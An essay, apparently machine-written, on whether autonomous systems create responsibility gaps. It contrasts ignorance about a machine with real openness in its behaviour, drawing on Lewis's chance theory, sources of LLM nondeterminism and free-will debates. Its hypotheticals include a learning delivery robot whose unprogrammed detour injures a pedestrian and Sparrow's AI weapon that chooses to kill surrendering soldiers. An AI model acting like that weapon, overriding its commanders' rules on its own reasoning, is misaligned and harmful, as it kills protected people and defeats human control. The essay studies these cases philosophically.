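# Subjective and objective uncertainty about AI behaviour and the responsibility gap

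## What a responsibility gap is and why uncertainty matters

A responsibility gap arises when an autonomous system causes harm for which, because of the system's autonomy, it would be unfair to blame anyone. In this debate, an autonomous system is a machine that carries out tasks in a changing environment without step-by-step human instruction, such as a self-driving car or a weapon that picks its own targets. The term "responsibility gap" dates from 2004, and philosophers have argued ever since about whether such gaps exist and how much they matter. Much of the argument concerns prediction, because the people who build and use these machines often cannot tell what the machines will do, and it seems unfair to blame people for what they could not foresee. A person can fail to predict a machine because she lacks information about it, or because there is not yet any fact about what it will do.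 On one view, lack of information can never produce a responsibility gap, and a gap requires a machine that really decides.

In an invented case, a grocery chain sends small wheeled robots along a town's pavements to deliver orders. The manufacturer designed the robots to learn from their deliveries by recording how long each stretch of a route takes and adjusting their driving to save time. After some weeks, one robot regularly leaves the pavement at a driveway, drives along the road outside a row of parked vans, and returns to the pavement at the next driveway. Nobody programmed this manoeuvre, and it never came up in testing. One evening a woman steps out between two of the vans to cross the road, and the robot hits her and breaks her ankle.

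The manufacturer points out that it tested the robots carefully and that this one learned the detour after it left the factory. The chain points out that it followed the manual. Blaming the robot seems pointless. Each of these points sounds reasonable, but together they leave no one to blame for the woman's injury.

### What fair blame requires

"Responsibility" has several senses, and people who argue about machines often confuse them. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Peter Königs (2022) takes the debate to be about accountability, meaning that a person is responsible for something when others can justly blame or praise her for it. He separates this from moral and legal liability, which are duties to compensate the victim imposed by morality and by law. Someone can be liable in either sense without being accountable. The grocery chain might owe the woman her medical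 bills simply because it profits from the robots, even if none of its staff did anything wrong. A court might order the manufacturer to pay under a product liability statute, whether or not anyone thinks it acted wrongly. Neither payment would show that somebody deserved blame, so neither would close a responsibility gap.

Fair blame has two standard conditions. The control condition requires that the person had sufficient control over what happened. The epistemic condition requires that she knew, or should have known, what might happen. Because the condition includes "should have known", people can't escape blame by failing to investigate. A manufacturer that skipped its road tests could hardly excuse itself by saying it didn't know how its robots would behave.

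### From the learning vehicle to the choosing weapon

Andreas Matthias built the original argument on these conditions in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the usual way of assigning responsibility for machines, in which the operator is responsible for what a machine does while it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. The specification is the operating manual, whether written or implied. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because candles don't normally explode. This arrangement is fair because the manual lets the operator predict, and so control, what the machine does.

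Matthias argues that learning machines break the arrangement, and gives two versions of an example about a vehicle on Mars. In the first, a technician on Earth steers the vehicle by radio. The signals take twenty minutes to travel, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias considers this an accident for which nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. In the second version, the vehicle steers itself and learns. After crossing each stretch of terrain, it stores a video image of the ground and an estimate of how hard it was to cross. When a similar image appears, the control program uses the stored estimate to decide whether to go around. The vehicle again falls into a hole, but this time the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly implemented, and that the program relied on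 data it gathered itself after landing.

Matthias generalises to machines that keep learning while in use. They learn by trial and error, so the programmer has to permit some errors. Control gradually passes from the programmer to the machine and the surroundings it learns from. He thinks statistics do not restore that control, because a good average across lifts does not guarantee what one lift will do on a particular afternoon. He concludes that there is a growing class of machine actions over which nobody has enough control to take responsibility. Society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face the responsibility gap. Another of his examples, similar to the delivery robot, is a robotic pet that finds that galloping saves battery power and runs into a small child.

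But the Mars example also creates a problem for Matthias. Nobody is to blame for the loss of the radio-controlled vehicle either, and that vehicle is not autonomous. The technician could not see the hole in time. If learning only makes a machine harder to predict, then the loss of the learning vehicle looks like the same accident with a different cause of ignorance, and it is unclear why it needs its own name. Matthias has to show that learning removes responsibility in a way that a sandstorm does not. He does not look for the answer in the debate about free will. In a footnote, he sets aside determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future, on the ground that society's practical problem stays the same however that debate ends.

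In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) does look to choice for the answer, though he leaves the nature of free will open. He imagines a war crime in which an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. There was no targeting error or confusion in the orders. The machine had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, but they do not justify what it did. Sparrow asks whether the designer, the commander or the machine should stand trial.

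The designers would deserve blame if they had been negligent, but they may have warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle takes on that risk. Sparrow puts more weight on the argument that a machine that learns from experience can make choices its designers neither predicted nor encouraged, which is part of what it means to call it autonomous. He compares the designers to parents, who are not to blame for what their children do after leaving home.

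Armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders a bombardment accepts that some shells will land off target. Sparrow grants that the comparison would be good enough if autonomy meant only unpredictability. He thinks it must mean more, because armies want "smart" weapons for their reliability, and it would be odd if a weapon became less dependable with every gain in autonomy. In his view, these weapons differ from artillery because they can choose. The commander's orders influence the machine without determining what it does, and if it is "really choosing" its targets, the commander is not to blame for the deaths.

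Sparrow argues that a machine can be responsible only if it can be punished, and can be punished only if it can suffer in a way that people would take seriously. They would have to feel sympathy for it, and remorse if it turned out to be innocent. Such a machine would be a moral person, so sending it to war would still put a person in danger. He doubts that any machine will meet this standard. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* considers the possibility he rejects, that robots could be responsible and fit subjects for punishment.

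The weapons Sparrow describes are therefore in the same position as child soldiers. Children make choices, so the adults who order them into battle do not fully control them, but children do not understand enough to bear the blame. Sparrow remarks that a child assassin might be a more reliable way of killing a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height, so his argument does not depend on children being unpredictable. He adds a premise from the ethics of war, that someone must be answerable for the deaths a war causes, and concludes that deploying such weapons would be wrong. The delivery robot case raises the question of blame without that premise.

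In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Thomas Simpson and Müller (2016) call Sparrow's argument a trilemma and observe that his gap is more specific than the one Matthias described. Matthias's gap requires only that a machine adapts and so becomes hard to predict. Sparrow's requires a machine that acts for reasons, well enough to relieve the humans of blame but not well enough to bear it itself. If an engineer could forecast every move of a learning machine, that would go a long way towards removing Matthias's gap, but Sparrow's might remain.

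### When the absence of blame counts as a gap

Königs gives the definition that is most useful for judging a case. He requires two things:

1. An autonomous system does something for which no one is responsible, neither the programmer, the manufacturer, the operator nor the system itself.
2. The system's autonomy is the reason why no one is responsible.

The requirement that no one be responsible is a moral one, about whether blame would be just. People's willingness to blame the grocery chain does not make the blame fair. Königs also does not think a gap requires a public demand for a culprit, though he allows that some might want to add this condition.

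Requiring autonomy to be the reason nobody is responsible excludes many cases. If nobody is ever responsible for anything because free will is an illusion, then nobody is responsible for the woman's ankle, but the robot's autonomy is not the reason. Königs also excludes the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to say who is responsible. Ann-Katrien Oimann's *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (2023), a survey of the debate on lethal autonomous weapons, explains that this is a different problem because the group is still responsible.

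The radio-controlled Mars vehicle does not meet the autonomy requirement. Whether the learning one does depends on what autonomy means. Königs counts a system as autonomous if it can cope with complex surroundings without a person stepping in, and if its decisions do not simply follow specific orders that someone gave it. The learning vehicle and the delivery robot both fit this description. Marc Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), argues that only a "strict free-will-like version" of autonomy generates gaps. He adds that nobody has yet built a robot that makes its own decisions, which would mean that no gap in his sense has occurred.

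### The thesis under examination

Subjective or objective uncertainty can explain why nobody could have predicted that the delivery robot would hit the woman. Uncertainty is subjective when someone does not know what a system will do, whether or not its behaviour is already fixed. It is objective when the state of the world and the laws of nature do not yet fix the behaviour, so even full knowledge of both would not remove the uncertainty. Philosophers express subjective uncertainty as credence, a person's degree of belief, and objective uncertainty as chance, a probability that does not depend on what anyone believes.

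Suppose that the robot's program, its stored route times and the images from its camera already fixed the path it would take that evening. An engineer could then have predicted the collision if she had had all of this information and a complete description of the street. Suppose instead that something about the path remained open until the last moment. Then no engineer could have predicted the collision, however much she knew. *The AI Responsibility Dilemma*, a forum post about a self-driving taxi that injures a pedestrian, relays an argument that the uncertainty about such a taxi is entirely subjective, because its code and the incoming sensor data determine what it does, even if observers struggle to predict it.

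According to the thesis, a responsibility gap can arise only if the system's behaviour was objectively open and the system settled it by a real decision. A real decision is an outcome that an agent settles by its own choice between options, rather than one settled by a fixed process or a random event. Philosophers disagree about what a real decision requires. The numbered version below is a reconstruction of the reasoning and does not follow any one author's wording.

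1. A harm is a responsibility gap only if the system's autonomy is the reason why it would be unfair to blame anyone.
2. If people simply did not know what the system would do, any excuse they have comes from their ignorance and not from the system's autonomy.
3. If the outcome was objectively open and a chance event settled it, any excuse they have comes from bad luck and not from the system's autonomy.
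4. The only remaining candidates are harms that the system brought about by a real decision.
5. A real decision requires that more than one outcome was objectively open beforehand.
6. So a responsibility gap can arise only where the outcome was objectively open and the system settled it by a real decision.
7. Where a system that is not itself fit for blame settles an outcome in this way, its decision relieves the people behind it, and a gap does arise.

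Premise 1 restates the autonomy requirement from Königs. Premise 4 assumes that only ignorance, chance and decision could excuse everyone when a machine does something unexpected. Statement 7 goes beyond the conclusion in 6, because someone could accept that a gap would need a real decision and still deny that even such a decision would excuse anyone.

Several philosophers hold parts of this thesis. Sparrow writes that mere randomness lends no support to a claim of autonomy, which is close to premise 3, and Champagne's strict notion of autonomy comes closest to the thesis as a whole. Susanne Burri's chapter *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?* (2018) argues against the idea that a targeting decision is always morally flawed simply because an autonomous weapon made it. Königs lists her among those who deny that responsibility gaps arise and among those who point out that negligent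 use of such systems is blameworthy. Champagne reports that she dismisses suggestions that robots could reach autonomy. Michael Robillard, in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons Is Getting Wrong* (2017), concludes that there are no killer robots, "just us", and counts her view as similar to his. These positions fit the thesis, but none depends on the difference between ignorance and objective openness, so crediting Burri with the thesis would go beyond the evidence.

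### Four claims to test

The thesis makes four claims, and each needs its own test.

- **Ignorance alone never makes a gap.** Matthias is the main opponent here, since his argument rests on the loss of prediction and control and treats determinism as irrelevant. If he is right, gaps may be common, because learning systems regularly surprise the people who made them.
- **Chance alone never makes a gap.** Sparrow's artillery case supports this. A shell may drift off target for reasons that nobody could know, and the officer who gave the order still answers for firing.
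- **A real decision needs objective openness.** Libertarians, in the free will debate, hold that people have free choice and that it requires determinism to be false, so they will be inclined to agree. Compatibilists hold that free choice and responsibility are possible even if determinism is true, so they have reason to disagree. If they are right, the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty loses most of its importance for blame, and the question becomes simply whether the machine decides.
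- **Such a decision would make a gap.** Sparrow and Champagne both think that a machine's own choice can relieve the people behind it. Simpson and Müller deny this for weapons that fall short of full autonomy, because in their view a robot's near-autonomy does nothing to absolve those who deploy it. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, add a difficulty from the other direction: if the weapon were a full moral agent, the gap would dissolve. A defender of the thesis therefore needs a machine with enough agency to relieve the humans and too little to take the blame itself.

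Crossing the question of openness with the question of decision gives four combinations.

| | No real decision | A real decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Behaviour already fixed** | A delivery robot whose program, memory and camera image leave only one path it can take | A person who weighs her reasons and chooses in a deterministic world (compatibilists accept this as a real decision; the thesis implies that there are no such cases) |
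| **Behaviour objectively open** | A delivery robot that picks one of two routes according to whether a radioactive atom decays within a second, assuming that decay is a matter of chance | A person who chooses while both options remain open, as libertarians picture human choice; a machine with the same power would belong here |

The thesis allows a responsibility gap only in the bottom right cell. In the other cells, either somebody was careless and deserves blame for that, or everyone took due care and the harm was an accident. *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023) similarly concludes that the harms caused by autonomous machines in general can be blameless, and that when someone is to blame, the blame is indirect and falls on designers, manufacturers or regulators.

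Most of the existing dispute concerns the columns. Oimann finds that authors who see no gap tend to treat an autonomous weapon as a tool whose decisions are delayed human decisions, while those who see one tend to compare it with a soldier. Neither comparison determines the row, because a soldier's choice may or may not have been fixed in advance, and a tool may contain a random component. The collision that broke the woman's ankle would have looked the same to every witness whichever row the delivery robot was in, so finding out the row requires looking at how the robot produces its behaviour.

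## Telling ignorance about a machine from real openness in what it will do

Philosophers of probability define the two kinds of uncertainty more exactly, and an investigator needs those definitions to find out whether the delivery robot could have stayed on the pavement that evening.

### Credence, chance and the Principal Principle

Write C(A | E) for a person's credence in an outcome A given her evidence E. She is subjectively uncertain about A when

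0 < C(A | E) < 1.

Write Pₜ(A) for the chance of A at time t, given the whole history of the world up to t and the laws of nature, whether or not anybody knows them. A is objectively uncertain at t when

0 < Pₜ(A) < 1.

Objective uncertainty can exist without the subjective kind. Someone who feels sure that a radioactive atom will survive the next minute has no subjective uncertainty, although the atom may have a real chance of decaying.

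The philosopher David Lewis (1980), in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, proposed a rule that connects the two, which he named the Principal Principle. Let X be the proposition that the chance of A at t is x, and let E be any "admissible" evidence, meaning information that bears on A only by bearing on its chance. Then for any reasonable starting credences C,

C(A | X and E) = x.

Someone who knows the chance of an outcome should believe in the outcome to that degree. Lewis gives the example of a coin that will be tossed at noon. A person who is sure that the coin is fair should have 50% credence in heads. If she then learns that the coin has a displaced centre of mass and fell heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, but somehow remains sure that the chance is 50%, her credence should stay at 50%, because these facts matter only as evidence about the chance. If a reliable witness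 of the toss then tells her that the coin fell heads, her credence should rise to nearly 100%. The witness's report is inadmissible evidence because it concerns the outcome directly.

Often a person does not know the chance of an event and has to spread her belief over several hypotheses about it. In Lewis's example, she gives 27% credence to the chance of heads being 50%, 22% to its being 35%, and 51% to its being 80%. Her credence in heads should be the weighted sum of these chances, 62%.

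Lewis calls uncertainty based on a known chance resilient, because new evidence about the past will not remove it. He normally counts all historical facts as admissible, including every detail of the coin and the tosser, however hard to discover. This leads to his second version of the principle, in which the chance of A at t is the credence a reasonable person would have if she knew the complete history up to t and the complete theory of how chances depend on history. An investigator's uncertainty about a machine was therefore ignorance if more facts about the machine's past would have removed it.

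Chances also change over time. Lewis imagines a person who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at each fork. Her chance of reaching the centre by noon might be 42% at the start, 26% by 11:30 after some bad turns, and 78% by 11:45. When the grocery chain sent out its robot, it may still have been open whether the woman would cross the road just then, but by the time the camera image reached the program, there may have been only one way the robot could move next. The thesis about responsibility gaps concerns what the system does, so the chances that matter most are those after the inputs arrive and before the machine responds.

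Lewis later replaced the principle with a variant, as *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* notes, but both versions give practically the same results in the cases discussed here. A more serious dispute concerns determinism. In a postscript that Loewer quotes, Lewis insisted that "There is no chance without chance", so that in a deterministic world every chance is 0 or 1. Glynn objects that this needs an argument, because deterministic theories such as classical statistical mechanics, which explains how gases behave by the motions of their molecules, yield probabilities between 0 and 1. *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* also defends chance in deterministic worlds. If these philosophers are right, a coin can have a 50% chance of heads even though history and the laws permit only one result. But that kind of chance would not support the thesis, which requires that the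 other result was possible. "Chance" therefore has Lewis's stricter meaning here.

### Where the unpredictability of AI systems comes from

Engineers often call an AI system "stochastic" or "nondeterministic" when its behaviour varies. These terms don't establish whether the behaviour was objectively open, which depends on where the variation comes from.

| Source | Kind of uncertainty | What would remove it |
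| --- | --- | --- |
| Opaque learned weights | Subjective | Running the same weights on the same input |
| Unforeseen inputs | Subjective as to the machine's response, though the arrival of the input may be open | Trying that input in advance |
| Continued learning | Subjective, unless the data it learns from are open | The starting state and all the data since |
| Seeded pseudorandom sampling | Subjective once the seed exists | The seed |
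| Hardware and batching | Subjective in the cases that researchers have traced | The hardware, the software and the other requests |
| Chaotic surroundings | Subjective under deterministic laws, and partly objective if tiny chance events grow large | Finer measurement, up to the limit that real chance sets |
| Hardware random number generator | Objective if it draws on a real chance process | Nothing available beforehand |

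Training adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents vary between runs, explains how a language model produces its output. The model computes a score for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and converts the scores into probabilities. A separate procedure, the decoder, then picks a token. Nobody can foresee the scores by reading billions of weights, but the scores follow by arithmetic from the weights and the text so far.

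Unforeseen inputs add ignorance about the world. Fraunhofer's *Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 1* gives the example of regional variations in road markings, which automated vehicles have trouble perceiving. An engineer who did not expect a marking could not have predicted the car's reaction to it, yet that reaction may have been determined since the last software update.

Continued learning is the source of uncertainty that worried Matthias most. In *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Lieber Institute, 2025), the law professor Charles Trumbull treats it as an additional layer of uncertainty, because a weapon that learns while active may change its behaviour without human input. Each change is still calculated from the machine's previous state and its new data, as the delivery robot's detour followed from the route times it had recorded. Learning makes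 the behaviour depend on a longer history, which is hard to reconstruct, but it doesn't leave open what the machine will do.

Sampling looks more like chance, because most chatbots do not always pick the most likely token. Their decoders use a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence that looks random. Hydari and Iqbal write the output as a function of the token probabilities and the generator's state. If that state, the weights, the text, the decoding procedure and the numerical environment are all fixed, the output is determined. So when a model assigns 70% to a token, that figure is a quantity in a calculation, not anyone's credence or the token's chance. Once the seed is set, the token's chance is 0 or 1 for practical purposes. If a physical chance process produced the seed, the output was open until then.

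*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, measured the variation that remains in a model's answers when sampling is switched off. At "temperature 0" the decoder always picks the most likely token, so identical requests should get identical answers. Researchers sent a large Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

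The cause was rounding. Computers store most of these numbers to limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The resulting tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the texts diverge from there. When the researchers replaced the routines involved with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new versions were slower. In a separate speed test, a batch of 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for other serving software that builds on the same finding.

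Thinking Machines Lab points out that the server was deterministic, in the sense that the same full set of requests would have produced the same outputs. Each user saw variation because she could not see the other users' requests. This is an unusually clear case of subjective uncertainty, which an experiment removed.

Different hardware has similar effects. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares three types of graphics processor, the chips that run most large models. With an earlier method for reducing variation, none of seven test multiplications gave exactly the same result on all three. Fixing the order of the additions made all seven match to the last bit. The differences can matter in practice. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan and colleagues,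 2025) reports that accuracy on a mathematics contest varied by up to 9% across 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size.

Chaotic surroundings are harder to classify. In a chaotic system, differences too small to measure quickly grow into large ones, as when a gust of wind shifts wet leaves under the robot's wheels. Chaos is compatible with determinism, so by itself it produces only ignorance, but it can also magnify real chance, if there is any. Lewis counts even a coin toss as a genuine chance process, because air resistance depends partly on the chance making and breaking of chemical bonds. Supporters of his view have argued more generally that openness at the quantum level carries over to larger events. Briggs's *Why Lewisians Should Love Deterministic Chance* rebuts the use of this argument as an objection to deterministic chance. It is unclear how much quantum-level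 openness affects events on a street within a few seconds.

A hardware random number generator is the strongest candidate for objective openness. It turns measurements of a physical process, such as the decay of atoms or the path of single photons, into digits. Loewer describes a version of quantum mechanics in which a system follows a deterministic law but at any moment has a chance of "collapsing" into a narrower state. The laws of such a theory specify several possible futures and a chance for each. If the theory is true and the device relies on collapses, a robot that consults the device has more than one possible future. A generator that relies on heat noise in a circuit is a weaker candidate, because in classical physics that noise would be deterministic chaos on a small scale.

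On a theory of this kind, though, almost everything is slightly open. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in a computer's memory, so even the most predictable robot has a tiny chance of doing something else. An assessor who took "strictly between 0 and 1" literally would find objective uncertainty in every accident. She should also ask how far the chance was from 0 or 1. If a robot had a 99.9999% chance of taking the road, she can treat that as certainty for any question of blame.

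### Unpredictable in principle

People sometimes say that advanced AI is unpredictable in principle, or "computationally irreducible", meaning that there is no quicker way to find out what it will do than to run it. This may be true of many systems, but it is a claim about how much computation prediction takes. For example, two computers could start with the same number and apply the same scrambling function a billion times, each time to the previous result. Nobody may know a shortcut to the final number, yet both computers must arrive at the same one unless one makes an error.

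An engineer who has the complete code and inputs but has not yet run the code can be uncertain about what it will do, even though her evidence already implies the answer. Lewis's idealised credences cannot represent this uncertainty, because a perfectly rational believer gives full credence to everything her evidence implies. Real people don't, so the definition of subjective uncertainty has to use their actual degrees of belief. The engineer's uncertainty is about logic and arithmetic, which makes it even further from chance than ignorance of a missing fact would be.

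Some machines can falsify any prediction they are shown, however much computing power the forecaster has. For example, a robot could read the operator's prediction from a screen and turn left if the screen shows "right" and right if it shows "left". Any prediction on that screen would be wrong. But the robot follows a two-line rule, so a person who watches the screen and doesn't reveal their own prediction to the robot can predict it perfectly.

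### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Machine learning has its own pair of terms, which look like translations of subjective and objective. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) defines epistemic uncertainty as the part due to lack of knowledge, which more information can reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty as the irreducible part due to randomness. Not knowing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail is epistemic uncertainty, because one can look it up, while not knowing how a coin will land is aleatoric.

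Their standard of irreducibility is looser than the one needed here. Objective uncertainty is what would remain for Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the complete state of the world and all its laws, and they allow that the demon could predict the coin. They also show that the split depends on how the engineer sets up the problem. If a classifier measures one feature of each object, two classes may overlap, and the uncertainty in the overlap counts as aleatoric. Adding a second feature can separate the classes completely, even though the objects have not changed and nothing about them was ever open.

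The labels can mislead even more for language models. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the usual formula, which splits the total spread of a prediction into an aleatoric term and an epistemic term. The epistemic term measures how much predictions differ among the models that fit the training data. But a deployed language model is a single fixed set of weights, and if an engineer treats it as the only candidate, the epistemic term is zero. All the spread then counts as aleatoric, including any that comes from gaps in the model's knowledge. A manufacturer could truthfully report that a system's remaining uncertainty was entirely aleatoric even though the system was deterministic and badly informed.

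Specialists do not agree on what the terms mean either. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes a learner that has only two models of a coin left, one in which it always lands heads and one in which it always lands tails. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the remaining models, but close to zero if it depends on how many models remain. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2024) concludes that researchers use the two words for too many different quantities to discuss them coherently.

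These measures usually describe a model's uncertainty about the world, whereas an investigator wants to know how uncertain people were about the model. For example, an image classifier can assign 99% probability to an answer that nobody expected it to give.

### Two robots and one credence

Two hypothetical robots help test whether blame depends on real openness in what a machine will do. Robot A is deterministic. On each trip it meets one of 10,000 sensor patterns, and it always fails on 3 of them. The operator knows that there are 3, but nobody can identify them, and she has no reason to think any pattern is more likely than another. Robot B has no pattern that always makes it fail, but a quantum random source in its controls gives it a 0.0003 chance of failing on each trip.

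Lewis's weighted sum gives her credence that each robot will fail on its next trip. With A, she is sure that once the pattern has arrived the chance of failure is either 1 or 0, and she does not know which:

(0.0003 × 1) + (0.9997 × 0) = 0.0003.

With B, she is sure the chance is 0.0003, so her credence is 0.0003 too. Suppose each robot fails once and causes the same injury. The parity argument holds that she is equally to blame, if at all, in both cases. She had the same reason to expect harm and the same options, and what she could fairly have been asked to do depends on those.

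Some rules for judging people under uncertainty fit this reasoning. Trumbull's Lieber Institute article explains that the law of armed conflict judges combatants on the information reasonably available to them at the time and does not require certainty. Miracchi (2021) argues in *Uncertainty and Meaningful Human Control* that control over a weapon cannot require total information, and that we should ask which uncertainties are permissible. Neither standard includes a test of whether perfect knowledge would have removed the uncertainty.

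If nobody could have identified the 3 patterns, A's operator has as good an excuse as B's, because she could not have acted on them. A being that knew everything about the past could have foreseen only A's failure, but no such being was available to warn her.

The argument depends heavily on that stipulation. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant when someone is forced to decide, but note that people can often refuse, delay or gather information first. When the operator has those options, the two robots differ. After A's first failure, its operator can look up the pattern in the log. Her credence that A will fail on that pattern again should be 1, and for each of the other 9,999 patterns it falls to about 0.0002. After B's first failure, its operator's credence is still 0.0003 for every pattern, however long she studies the log. If A's operator sends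 it back to the same pattern the next day, she can't claim to be in the same position as B's operator. Ignorance can bring a duty to investigate, but when the chance is already known there is nothing more to find out, and the only remedies are to change the machine or use it less.

Real learning systems also rarely come with a figure as firm as 0.0003. Matthias could object that robot A is too well understood to represent them, and this seems right. An operator who has no idea how often her machine fails is in a worse position than either operator in the example, but this is because she knows less, and adding a quantum source to the machine would not help her.

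So the parity argument supports only the conclusion that objective openness alone does not change what an operator deserves when credence, evidence and options are the same. It does not show that a risk of 0.0003 is acceptable, which depends on how burdensome precautions would have been. It also leaves open the case that matters most to the thesis, a machine that makes real decisions, because neither robot makes one and a random source may not amount to one. Still, anyone who accepts Sparrow's verdict on artillery has reason to hold both operators responsible. If the officer is responsible for firing a shell with a known scatter, then the operator of B is responsible for sending it out, and by parity so is the operator of A.

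### What a replay can and cannot establish

An assessor's main test is to run the machine again under the same conditions. For a system like the delivery robot, she could do this as follows.

1. Recover the weights, the software versions, the memory as it stood before the accident, the sensor data, the seed and any output from hardware random number generators.
2. Run the system on the same type of hardware with all of this in place, many times.
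3. If the behaviour varies, look for an input that nobody recorded, such as the batch size.
4. Once the behaviour is stable, change one thing at a time, starting with the seed and the random digits, to see which of them the accident depended on.

The third step requires patience. Cooper and colleagues at first saw answers differ between chips for up to 37.6% of prompts in tests that should have shown no difference. The cause was a template that inserted the current date into the model's instructions, so tests that ran past midnight used different text. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists driver versions and library updates among the factors that can change results even with a fixed seed. For agents that use outside tools, Hydari and Iqbal recommend replaying recorded tool responses, because fixing the seed does not stop a web page or database from changing. They add that customers of a hosted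 model usually cannot control server conditions, in which case only the provider can run a proper replay.

If the replays match, the assessor knows that the recorded inputs were enough to produce the behaviour, but not yet that the behaviour was fixed in advance. Robot B will also repeat its failure exactly if she feeds it the recorded digits from its quantum source. B differs in where its digits came from, which she can learn only by examining the device.

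Running B with fresh digits would eventually reveal the variation, but a rare failure can take many runs to appear. If each run has a 0.0003 chance of failure, 1,000 runs have about a 74% chance of showing none, and she would need roughly 10,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Identical results from a short series of runs are therefore weak evidence against a small real chance of failure.

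Variation between replays is weak evidence that a machine's outputs were objectively open. The 80 accounts of Feynman's life came from a deterministic server. A good pseudorandom generator passes the same statistical tests as a quantum source, so no pattern in the outputs will show that they were objectively open.

Tests on a robot also cannot establish whether physics is deterministic. On the collapse theory that Loewer describes, robot B's failure was open until the source produced its digits. Bohmian mechanics, a rival theory, yields the same statistics from deterministic laws and from exact particle positions that nobody can know in advance. If that theory is true, the positions fixed B's failure before the trip began, and B differs from A only in where the unknown facts are. The thesis would then imply that no machine has ever caused a responsibility gap, since no machine's behaviour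 was objectively open. B's operator would have had the same evidence and the same credence of 0.0003 on either theory.

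## Telling a decision from a chance event

An engineer could build a weapon that fires at whatever is in front of it if an atom in a speck of radioactive material decays within the next second. If decay is a matter of chance, the weapon's behaviour is objectively open until that second is over. But the weapon doesn't decide anything, because no feature of the target affects whether it fires, not even whether the target is a soldier or a tree. So a decision requires more than openness, and the thesis about responsibility gaps depends on what else it requires.

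People also do things that were not determined in advance but that they did not choose. *On Robert Kane's Account of Self-Forming Actions* discusses an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin in which he misses a short putt of a kind he has often holed. If a chance event in his nerves caused the miss, he could have holed the putt given the same past and laws of nature. He had an alternative, but he did not miss freely, because he neither wanted nor tried to miss.

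### The luck objection

Critics of libertarianism think every undetermined choice resembles Austin's putt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* gives a version of their argument in which someone decides to steal.

1. Until the moment she decided, there was a chance that she would decide not to steal.
2. So there is a possible world exactly like the actual one up to that moment in which she decides not to.
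3. Nothing about her, or about anything else before that moment, accounts for the difference between the two worlds.
4. So the difference is a matter of luck, and she is not responsible for her decision.

If this argument is sound, chance settles every open outcome, including what people call decisions. The thesis would then allow no responsibility gaps, so its defender needs a successful libertarian reply.

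One reply rejects the third step. The thief's desire for money made her decision more likely and caused it without guaranteeing it. If she had refrained, her wish to act rightly would have explained that in the same way. Each outcome then has an explanation, but a critic can still ask why she acted on one desire when she might have acted on the other. The philosopher Alfred Mele points instead to the earliest choices in a life. A small boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy deserves a little credit, even if there was a chance until then that he would snatch it. As his choices shape his character, and with it the probabilities of his later choices, his responsibility grows.

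### Torn decisions

Robert Kane (2009), in *Libertarianism*, places the crucial openness in "self-forming actions", in which someone torn between two things she wants shapes her character by choosing. His example is a businesswoman who sees an assault in an alley on her way to an important meeting. Out of conscience she wants to stop and get help, and out of ambition she wants to go on. Kane pictures two networks of neurons in her brain, one for each set of motives. The conflict makes her brain sensitive to tiny chance events, and each network produces noise that obstructs the other. She is trying to make both choices at once, so whichever she makes, she succeeds at something she was trying to do, despite interference that might have stopped her.

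Kane supports this with cases in which chance only obstructs what someone is trying to do. In one, a man swings his arm at his wife's glass table to break it, though chance events in his nerves could stop him from succeeding. If the table breaks, he can hardly blame chance. In another, three assassins each kill a prime minister, one with a 50% chance of success, one with 80% and one with 100%. The first had less control than the third, but nobody would halve the first assassin's sentence. These cases support the claim that chance alone never creates a responsibility gap, at least where people aim at the harm, which the grocery chain did not.

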